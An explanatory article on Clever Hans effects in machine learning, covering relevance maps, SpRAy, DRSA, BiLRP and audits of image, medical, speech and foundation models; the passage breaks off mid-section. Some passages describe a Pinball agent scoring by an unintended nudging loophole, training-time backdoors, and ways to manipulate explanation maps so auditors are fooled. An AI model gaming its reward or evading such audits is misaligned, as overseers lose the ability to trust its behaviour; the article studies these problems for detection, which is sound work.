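# Clever Hans effects in machine learning: the Berlin research on exposing shortcut strategies

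## What a Clever Hans effect is and how relevance maps show it

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he got them by watching the person who asked. Machine learning researchers say a trained model shows a Clever Hans effect when it similarly gives right answers for wrong reasons, for example by recognising photographs of horses from a copyright tag in the corner.

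Much of the research on the effect comes from Berlin. Its main authors include Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, who did much of this work at the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin), and Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). Several of them also belong to the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), and their co-authors have included researchers in Singapore and Seoul. The work developed from paper to paper, without an overall plan at the start.

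### The horse and the test

Hans belonged to a Mr von Osten, who had taught him with counting balls and number cards. The horse seemed to add, multiply, read, tell dates and name musical notes. Many people suspected fraud, but Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men found no deliberate trick. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a closer inquiry, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that October and November.

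Pfungst's main method, described in *Clever Hans* (1911), was to give the horse the same kind of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When asked to tap the number on a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sum.

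Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, and tests with blinders showed that he needed to see it. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Smaller blinders gave unclear results because he could see past the edges. Pfungst suspected that a newspaper report of Hans answering correctly in blinders came from tests with these smaller ones.

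Hans took his cues from people's small movements. After asking a question, they bent slightly forward to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Pfungst also noticed that the horse never seemed to look at the things he was supposed to count, and constantly strained to see the questioner.

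Psychologists still draw from the case the rule that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response, as Beran (2012) puts it in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* More trials of the usual kind would not have helped, because they all contained the cue.

### The effect in a model

A model shows a Clever Hans effect when its correct predictions rest on input features that are irrelevant to the task and may be absent when the model is used. Often the feature is an artefact, such as a tag, a logo or a strip of padding, that accompanies one class of images by accident. The link between artefact and class is a spurious correlation, which holds in the collected data but not in general. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) warn in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that a model with such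 a strategy will probably fail in the real world, where the correlation may be missing.

A Clever Hans effect differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, so it had not overfitted in the usual sense. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

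Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, distinguish the effect from two kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, and the alteration works only on that input. A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants during training, such as a grey pixel in a fixed place. The attacker adds it to images of several classes and relabels them all as the target class, so the model learns to predict that class whenever the pattern is present, whatever else the image contains. A Clever Hans artefact enters the data unintentionally and appears in only one or a few classes. It also occurs alongside genuine signs of the class (the tagged photograph does contain a horse), which makes its influence on the model weaker and, according to Anders and colleagues, harder to detect.

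"Shortcut learning" is the wider term, which Geirhos and colleagues use for any decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. They list the Clever Hans effect among several older names for the problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, treats Clever Hans behaviour as matching its formal definition of a shortcut. In practice the two terms overlap almost entirely and differ mostly in emphasis. Geirhos and colleagues identify a shortcut by how the model performs on different test data, while the Berlin researchers look for the features behind a correct answer.

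The usual test, cross-validation, misses Clever Hans effects. Researchers split a collection at random into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. This guards well against overfitting, but every part comes from the same collection, so the artefact appears in all of them.

An invented collection contains 1,000 photographs of horses, 200 of them with a tag, and no other picture in it has a tag. This share is realistic, since Lapuschkin and colleagues found tags on about 20% of the horse images in a widely used benchmark. If the collection is split into five parts for testing, each part has about 200 horse photographs, 40 of them tagged. Model A labels every tagged picture as a horse and recognises 70% of the untagged horses by the animal itself. It finds all 40 tagged horses and 112 of the 160 untagged ones, or 152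 of 200 (76%). Model B ignores the tag and recognises 76% of all the horses by the animal itself, so it also finds 152.

Cross-validation cannot distinguish Model A from Model B, but on new photographs without tags, Model A drops to 70% and Model B stays at 76%. Model A's errors on tagged photographs of other objects may do more damage. Given 1,000 photographs of cars, 200 of them tagged, it classifies those 200 as horses. The test could not detect this mistake because it contained no tagged cars. Scoring tagged and untagged horses separately would have exposed Model A's reliance on the tag (100% against 70%), but only someone who already suspected the tag would have thought to do this.

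In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) write that in models that learn without task labels, too, cross-validation does not reveal the flaw and errors may surface only after deployment. Collecting more data from the same kind of source does not help much either. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

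### When is a strategy wrong?

Water behind a boat is a harder case than a copyright tag. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches from across an image and classifies the summary. Their scores on photographs of boats were fairly close, with 77% average precision for the network and 71% for the older model. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the pictures with boats above the rest. But the network relied mainly on the boat, while the older model relied mainly on the water below it. Bach and colleagues expected the older model to do far worse on boats out of the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues later tested both models on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the network, while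 the Fisher vector model produced strong evidence against a boat and classified the picture as "aeroplane".

It is not obvious whether using the water counts as a Clever Hans effect. Bach and colleagues call the water a "contextual" feature and the horse tag an "artefactual" one, but they discuss both as undesirable. In the same paper they find it sensible for a model to use rail tracks as evidence for a train, and it is hard to see how rail tracks differ in principle from water. The Darmstadt survey distinguishes correlations more clearly, by their origin. Some exist in the world, such as the one between water birds and water, while others come from how people gathered the data, such as a photographer's tag. The survey counts both as spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature.

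The water clearly meets one condition of the definition used here, since boats also stand in dry docks. Whether it bears on the task depends on what the model is for. A harbour camera that counts boats afloat could rely on water without much harm, but a shipyard's inventory system could not. There is probably no honest use in which the copyright tag would be acceptable evidence for a horse.

Anders and colleagues concede the general point: whether a feature is an artefact or a harmless one often depends on how people expect the model to behave and on expert knowledge of the field. Lapuschkin and colleagues even grant that, in the world as the flawed dataset portrays it, linking horses to tags is completely valid. Researchers also differ in what they object to. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four grounds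 for objecting to a correlation, with many papers using more than one:

| Ground for objection | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 36% |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 18% |

Only 4% of the papers used the causal definition that is standard in statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends and is rarely a property of the data alone.

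So "wrong" has to mean wrong for a stated purpose. Once someone has said where the model will be used and on what pictures, we can still check whether the strategy fails there, by removing the tag or by photographing boats on land. The definition in this line of work relies mainly on relevance and generalisation. That seems better than relying on difference from human judgement, because in medicine, for instance, people may want a model that does better than a doctor.

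Experts' expectations can also be mistaken. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that people may learn something new from the explanations of a model they have reason to trust, and they cite a model of gene sequences whose explanations show which patterns mark splice sites. A surprising feature may therefore be an artefact or a discovery, and it takes further work to tell which.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

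All of this requires a way to find out which features a model relies on. Pfungst could watch where the horse was looking, while researchers studying a model can compute a relevance map, which scores how much each input feature (each pixel, in an image) contributed to one prediction. They usually draw it as a heatmap over the picture. The Berlin group's main method for computing these maps is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), published in 2015.

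A neural network consists of layers of neurons, simple units that add up weighted inputs from the layer below and pass the result through a fixed function. A picture enters at the bottom, and a score for "horse", say, comes out at the top. LRP begins with this ordinary forward pass and keeps a record of each neuron's activity. It then assigns the whole output score to the output neuron as its relevance, and works backwards. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

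Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here j stands for a neuron in the upper layer and i for one in the layer below. The contribution zᵢⱼ is typically the activity of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. The fraction is i's share of the total contribution to j.

Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1. The contributions add up to 4, so the first input receives three quarters of the relevance, or 6, and the second receives one quarter, or 2. A lower neuron usually feeds several upper ones, and the outer sum in the formula adds the shares it receives from them. If the first input also received 1 from another neuron, its relevance would be 7. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

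The scores passed back from a neuron add up to that neuron's own score, as 6 and 2 add up to 8. Anders and colleagues compare this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. The scores of all the pixels therefore sum to the model's output, so a reader can work out how much of the output LRP attributes to any part of the image. If the output for "horse" is 10 and the scores of a tag's pixels sum to 7, LRP attributes 70% of the output to the tag.

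The basic rule produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. With inputs of 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, and a relevance of 8 turns into scores of 240 and −232. These still add up to 8, but they would dwarf the other scores in the map. One common remedy adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks exact conservation, but they used it for the Fisher vector model because it gave the best maps. Other variants treat positive and negative contributions separately. The map therefore depends to some degree on which variant the analyst chooses.

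To test relevance maps, Bach and colleagues overwrote image regions with noise, starting with those LRP had scored highest. The model's score fell faster than when they chose regions at random. This is good evidence that the maps pick out regions the model uses, but not that every detail of a map is right.

Sensitivity analysis, an older method, instead uses the gradient of the output to measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. For example, if a model adds its first input to 5 times its second, and the inputs are 6 and 0.4, the output is 8. The LRP scores are 6 and 2, the amounts the two inputs contribute. The gradients are 1 and 5, so sensitivity analysis ranks the second input higher. Both results are correct, but only the LRP scores add up to the output. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied both methods to a network playing a ball game, LRP marked the ball,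 while the gradient was strongest in the area around it, roughly where the ball would have had to be to change the prediction most.

Even a good map doesn't show the full chain of causes from input to output, only where the evidence is, and a person still has to recognise that the bright patch in the corner is a copyright tag. Each map also covers only one prediction. The benchmark with the tagged horses contains 9,963 images, far more than people normally look through, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found inspecting individual maps too laborious to do at scale.

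## How shortcuts were found in image classifiers and game-playing agents

Lapuschkin and colleagues started with individual maps, and their main example was the copyright tag. The models in their 2019 study are long out of date, but papers on the Clever Hans effect still cite the study as the standard case.

### Two ways to recognise a horse

The researchers compared the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network from the boat example on PASCAL VOC 2007, an image benchmark with 20 object classes. The network was the Caffe reference model, which had learned 1,000 classes from the much larger ImageNet collection before the researchers trained it further on PASCAL VOC pictures. Its mean average precision was higher overall, at 72.12% against 59.99%, but the two models scored almost the same on horses, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

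The relevance maps showed that the network relied mainly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model relied mainly on the lower left corner, where the source tag was. The tagged pictures all came from one horse-themed website, and nobody working with the benchmark had noticed for almost a decade.

When the researchers then cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's prediction hardly changed. The researchers also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the car as a horse once the tag was added. Across the test pictures, the Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones,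 while the tag made little difference to the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why only one of the models learned to use the tag. The Fisher vector model summarises eight areas of the picture separately, so a mark that is always in the same corner gets its own set of numbers, which the model can easily weight. PASCAL VOC is also small and not very varied. The network had already been trained on zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, and probably needed only to regroup features it had learned there.

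### Two Atari games

The same study examined networks that had learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. Each network receives the last four screen frames and estimates how many points each possible move will bring in the long run. The program makes the move with the highest estimate, except for one time in ten, when it moves at random.

In *Video Pinball*, the network scored above human level without using the flippers. It steered the ball only by nudging the table, never hard or often enough to register a tilt. It first got the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earns an extra ball. Meanwhile, the maps showed relevance on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved to a passage at the top left, where the network kept the ball bouncing back and forth for points. The maps showed no relevance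 on the flippers at any stage.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a kind of cheating, but it differs from the horse case because nudging reliably produces points in this game, while a tag does not make an animal a horse. The features with high relevance (the ball, the passages, the icons) all matter for scoring points. The problem is that the designers presumably did not intend the score to reward nudging, and that a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong pushes. In their discussion, Lapuschkin and colleagues list the tag as a dataset artefact and the nudging as a game loophole.

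It seems better to keep "Clever Hans effect" for the classifier's reliance on the tag and to call the Pinball strategy an exploited loophole, because the remedies are different. Pictures of untagged horses and tagged cars would weaken the link between tag and horse. More games of Pinball under the same rules would only confirm that nudging works, so someone would have to change the rules or the reward. There is still a case for using one term for both, since each model got a high score in a way that people might not accept, the score did not show this, and the strategy could fail after a change, such as an update to the game that penalises nudging.

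*Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, gave a more favourable picture. The researchers trained six networks and saved each one at 200 points during training. They then computed maps for the same 500 game frames at every stage, and measured the relative relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnels that open at the sides of the wall:

r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

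If the ball takes up 1% of the frame and receives 20% of the relevance, r is 20. The ball became important first and the paddle a little later. After about 40 to 50 of the 200 stages, relevance on the tunnels began to rise. This coincided with a change in play. Like good human players, the networks had begun to open a tunnel and send the ball above the wall, where it scores quickly without further moves.

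Even so, the network was less capable than its score suggested. If it lost the ball late in the game with the paddle far from the centre, it did not launch a new one, and play stalled until a random move launched one. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this happened because the network had seen too few screens with almost no bricks left.

### Sorting thousands of maps

The Berlin researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a five-step method for examining whole datasets. It groups similar relevance maps so that a person has to look at only a few groups.

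1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The researchers used 20 × 20 squares and added up the relevance within each square. Sizes from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside and few links to the outside.
4. Look for an eigengap, a jump in a list of numbers that indicates how many groups there are.
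5. Have a person inspect the groups.

The numbers in step 4 are the eigenvalues of a matrix L = D − W. W records the strength of the link between every two maps, and D records the total strength of each map's links. L has one eigenvalue of exactly 0 for every group that has no links to the rest. Suppose four maps form two separate pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. The groups are no longer fully separate, but the jump is still in the same place. (The study used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

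For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, there were jumps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and the researchers identified four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide pictures

The network's maps formed one main group, and so did the original photographs. The separate groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector model used the photographs.

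With SpRAy, the researchers also found a possible shortcut in the network that they had missed when looking through relevance maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue strips. One small group of aeroplane maps had high relevance along the top and bottom edges, which suggested that the network used the padding as evidence for an aeroplane.

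The researchers tested the idea by making the pictures square in other ways. Mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, and padding it with a plain colour or random noise all lowered the average score for "aeroplane" on aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or random colours did. Plain sky-blue padding also raised the aeroplane score of pictures with no aeroplane in them. Most of the relevance was still on the aeroplanes, so the network did not depend mainly on the padding. But this network, which had looked sound on horses, had also learned a shortcut, which the researchers had introduced when they prepared the data.

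SpRAy compares whole maps, so it works best when an artefact stays in one place. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) refined the approach by analysing the activity of neurons in a middle layer of the network. Their method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), searches for combinations of neurons (subspaces) that each carry a distinct part of the relevance, then draws a separate map for each. For one picture of a basketball game, the four maps showed the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

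For example, two neurons with activities of 3 and 1 might have relevances of 6 and 2, for a total of 8. DRSA can also divide this total between the direction in which both neurons rise together and the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The relevance of a direction is the activity along it multiplied by the model's response along it, where each neuron's response is its relevance divided by its activity (here 2 for both). The shared direction then receives all 8 and the opposed direction receives 0. The total is the same whichever directions are used. DRSA chooses directions that have especially high relevance for some pictures, while keeping the relevance fairly balanced between subspaces.

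Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA and SpRAy on a known artefact, a watermark of Chinese characters that the image network VGG16 used to recognise cartons. They measured how well each method separated pictures in which the watermark played a role from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of four DRSA subspaces scored 0.909, and the best of four SpRAy clusters scored 0.842. This is a modest gain on a single artefact, but the researchers expect DRSA's advantage to be larger for artefacts whose position varies between pictures.

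### From a map to a judgement

In a commentary on the 2019 study, Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *Gazing into Clever Hans machines*, compares such tools to the way people infer what others intend from where they look. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that explanations let us judge whether a model has a sound strategy. They do not set out the argument in steps, but it seems to need something like this:

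1. A relevance map shows which features the model used.
2. Groups of similar maps correspond to the model's strategies.
3. A person who looks at a group can recognise a wrong strategy.
4. So people can judge from the maps whether the model solves the task in a valid way.

Relevance maps do not always show what the model used, as researchers at TU Berlin themselves found. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that changes to a picture that a viewer would hardly notice could turn its relevance map into almost anything while keeping the model's output about the same. One altered map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Chormai and colleagues later did this to LRP maps of 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers, and on average the altered maps were closer to the false target than to the original.

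*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a developer can also manipulate the maps by changing the model instead of the pictures. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. The developer can therefore retrain the model so that its output changes differently as the input moves away from real photographs. This can alter the maps while the predictions on real photographs stay the same, which matters if an auditor has reason to distrust the developer.

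Explanation maps can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. A model counted as relying on the added signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. The researchers then compared the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On the dog photographs, simple gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so a bright tag on such a map is not evidence that the model relies on it. The researchers did not test LRP, which may do better.

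The edited pictures overcome this objection for the horse classifier. Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car changed the model's answers. The researchers needed the map only to know where to cut, so these results don't depend on it. The padding tests work in the same way.

SpRAy's groups correspond only roughly to strategies. It split the tag strategy into two groups because the tag lies in different parts of upright and wide pictures. In Pinball, it similarly split the play around the top left passage into one group with the ball high and another with the ball low. It can also miss a strategy. The Fisher vector model relied on empty sky to recognise aeroplanes, but this was less apparent in the eigenvalues than in a two-dimensional plot of the maps. These errors seem tolerable if a person checks the groups, although a shortcut that affects only a few pictures, or appears in a new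 place each time, could easily go unnoticed.

**Can a person recognise a wrong strategy?** This seems to me the weakest step. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median ratings for models that relied on an added signal:

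| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but those who did not know what to look for did not clearly reject the flawed models. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group clearly rejected them, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance. The blurred background, which has no obvious outline, was even harder to detect. The researchers had trouble revealing it with these methods even when they tested for it directly. A bright background on a relevance map might mean that the model uses the blur, the colour or the scenery.

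Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown spurious correlations, and concludes that some may be effective. The Berlin study also shows that explanations can work in this situation, since nobody had suspected the tag or the padding. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy. One of their measures assumes that the user sees only images without the artefact, whereas SpRAy goes through the whole collection, including any tagged pictures. Still, the history of the padding supports both sides, because experts missed it when they looked at the maps, then found it once the software had grouped them. We don't know how many other shortcuts everyone has missed.

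If a map points to a tag and cutting out the tag changes the answer, we can therefore say with some confidence that the model is flawed for use on untagged pictures. Maps that all look sensible offer some reassurance, but they do not show that the model is valid.

### Audits by other groups

Researchers elsewhere have since looked for similar effects in medical data. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) in Graz examined a common step in preparing brain scans. Skull-stripping software removes everything outside the brain, which leaves a sharp artificial edge around it. The group used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans together when dividing the data.

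They trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the scans: with and without the skull, each in the original greyscale and in three black-and-white forms that remove most of the texture. Accuracy was 71.12% on the original scans with the skull and 81.63% on those without it. It was still between 78.12% and 81.56% on the black-and-white scans without the skull, so accuracy hardly depended on the texture of the brain tissue. LRP maps placed most of the relevance along the edge of the brain.

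Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect. I think it is more like relying on the water behind the boat than on the copyright tag. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline may contain real information about the disease, and the paper describes brain volume as a well-established feature. One of the black-and-white versions with the skull intact reached 77.95%, which suggests that the artificial edge is not essential. Still, the audit shows that the networks were not using the fine changes in tissue that a doctor might hope for, and that a routine preparation step can change what a model relies on.

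Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, used a simpler test, without relevance maps. Many researchers try to detect illnesses from recordings of speech. If a model can do this from the silent parts alone, it is probably using something other than speech, such as background noise or the microphone. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on the full recording, and on the parts in which software detected no speech. They tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. One of the five collections contains only people who stutter, so for that collection the classifiers predicted where each recording was made.

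These are the results with features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0. The scores are weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect:

| Collection | Predicted | First second | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
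| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The evidence is strongest for TORGO, where silence worked slightly better than speech. Removing background noise lowered the silence score from 0.90 to 0.71, as expected if the noise were part of the cue. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test group of one fifth contains about three people. The depression result is less striking than it looks, because about three quarters of the participants were not depressed, and a model that labeled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. For MDVR-KCL, silence was of little use with these features.

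Jouaiti and Ma do not claim to have found the exact cues. In TORGO, loudness seemed a likely cue because it ranked highest among the features the classifier used. But the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence after they adjusted all the recordings to the same overall loudness.

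## Shortcuts in unsupervised and foundation models

The horse classifier's reliance on a tag affected only that classifier. Many newer systems, however, are built on shared foundation models, which are large pretrained models that turn each input into a list of numbers (its representation). Developers then train a small downstream model for their own task on those numbers. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that a flaw in the shared representation can therefore pass to every downstream model. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the figures here come from the August 2024 preprint.

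Most foundation models are trained by unsupervised learning, without task labels. The model learns from the structure of the data or from accompanying text, before anyone has decided what the representation will be used for. This makes it harder to say which features are irrelevant. For example, a feature that detects human faces is useful in many applications but harmful in one that identifies fish.

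The study's main example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Other researchers trained CLIP further on radiology images and captions, and called the result PubMedCLIP. BIFOLD describes CLIP and similar models as a "single point of failure" in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*.

### Explaining why two images look alike

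A representation has no score for "horse" that LRP could trace back to the pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained the similarity between two images, which they measured by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Their method, BiLRP, comes from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), and it divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image:

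BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Here Φₖ(x) is the kth number in the representation of image x, and LRP(Φₖ(x)) is the ordinary relevance map for that number. The sign ⊗ means that every entry of the first map multiplies every entry of the second.

Suppose the representation has only one number, which is 4 for one X-ray and 2 for another, so the similarity is 4 × 2 = 8. Each X-ray has two regions, a printed label and the lungs. The relevance maps are (3, 1) and (2, 0), which gives four products:

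| | Label in second X-ray (2) | Lungs in second X-ray (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Label in first X-ray (3) | 6 | 0 |
| Lungs in first X-ray (1) | 2 | 0 |

The products sum to 8, and 6 of the 8 come from the two labels. A real representation has many numbers, so BiLRP makes one such table for each number and adds the tables together. Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so the researchers merge pixels into patches, leave out pairs with scores near zero, and draw the rest as lines between the images.

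### Chest X-rays

To imitate the start of the pandemic, when COVID-19 images were scarce, Kauffmann and colleagues merged two collections. One had 2,597 older X-rays from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19. The other, from GitHub, had 342 positive and 193 negative images from many sources. Using BiLRP, they found that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because both images had text annotations.

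The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the PubMedCLIP representation. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative images so that each class counted equally. The negative test images show what this figure hides:

| Source of negative images | Number | Wrongly flagged as COVID-19 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (one hospital) | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| GitHub (many sources) | 25 | 10 | 40% |
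| All | 70 | 10 | 14% |

The overall rate is low only because most of the negatives came from the easy source. In a clinic with images as varied as GitHub's, the rate would be closer to 40%, although 25 images leave a wide margin of error (roughly 23% to 59%).

Relevance maps suggest that the classifier made the mistakes because it treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. About 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH, and the negatives from GitHub had different marks, so the classifier lacked its usual evidence that they were negative.

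This is good evidence that the classifier used a shortcut, but weaker evidence that it inherited the shortcut from PubMedCLIP. All the NIH images were negative, so telling the sources apart would help any classifier trained on the merged collection. The preprint has no supervised baseline for the X-rays, so the 40% doesn't show how much of the problem comes from PubMedCLIP. The BiLRP maps are more informative on this point because they describe the representation before a classifier was trained on it.

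### Trucks and fish

The ImageNet experiments compare CLIP with a supervised baseline, which learned from ImageNet's labels, and with SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learned from pictures alone. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. It learns to give the two versions similar representations and to keep different pictures apart. BarlowTwins also learns to match altered versions, but it uses a different method to prevent all pictures from getting the same representation. All four models had the same basic network design, ResNet50, and the researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

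BiLRP showed that CLIP matched images of two garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched the trucks themselves. Some kinds of fish are photographed mostly in the hands of the person who caught them. In these photos, CLIP matched the people's faces, SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched their bodies, and none of the three models responded much to the fish.

To measure the consequences, the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 truck test pictures. For fish, they selected the pictures with people in them and reweighted the classes, so that a person in the picture said less about the species. These are the accuracies in per cent:

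| Representation | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish, without people | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 84.2 |

The truck result is convincing even though CLIP's loss of 4.5 points amounts to only 18 pictures. On the pictures with logos, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks that it classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

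The fish results are more mixed. BarlowTwins scored 5.5 points lower on pictures with people than on pictures without them, as one would expect if people misled it. SimCLR fell from 82.2% to 78.6% on pictures with people, but it scored 78.4% on pictures without them, so the fall is little evidence that people misled it. The kinds of error support Kauffmann and colleagues better. On pictures with people, in more than 70% of their errors, SimCLR and BarlowTwins each mistook the fish for one of the six species that most often appear with people in the original data, compared with 55.4% for the supervised model.

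CLIP matched pictures of fish by the human faces in them, but a classifier built on it lost only 2.7 points on pictures with people and did slightly better on them than on pictures without people. A downstream classifier can weight some parts of the representation more heavily than others, so it does not have to rely on the features that dominate the similarity between two images.

### Missed defects in factories

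Anomaly detection is an older use of unsupervised learning. A detector learns from pictures of intact products and gives a high score to anything unusual. D2Neighbors, a simple detector in the study, compares a new picture with the stored ones pixel by pixel and scores it by roughly the squared distance to the nearest one. The researchers kept the five of 15 product categories on which it did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

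Relevance maps placed most of the score on the real defects but spread a noticeable part over the background. To find out what this part consisted of, the researchers added a "virtual layer", which converts the picture into frequencies and straight back. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The two conversions cancel out, so the score stays the same, but LRP can stop between them and assign relevance to frequencies.

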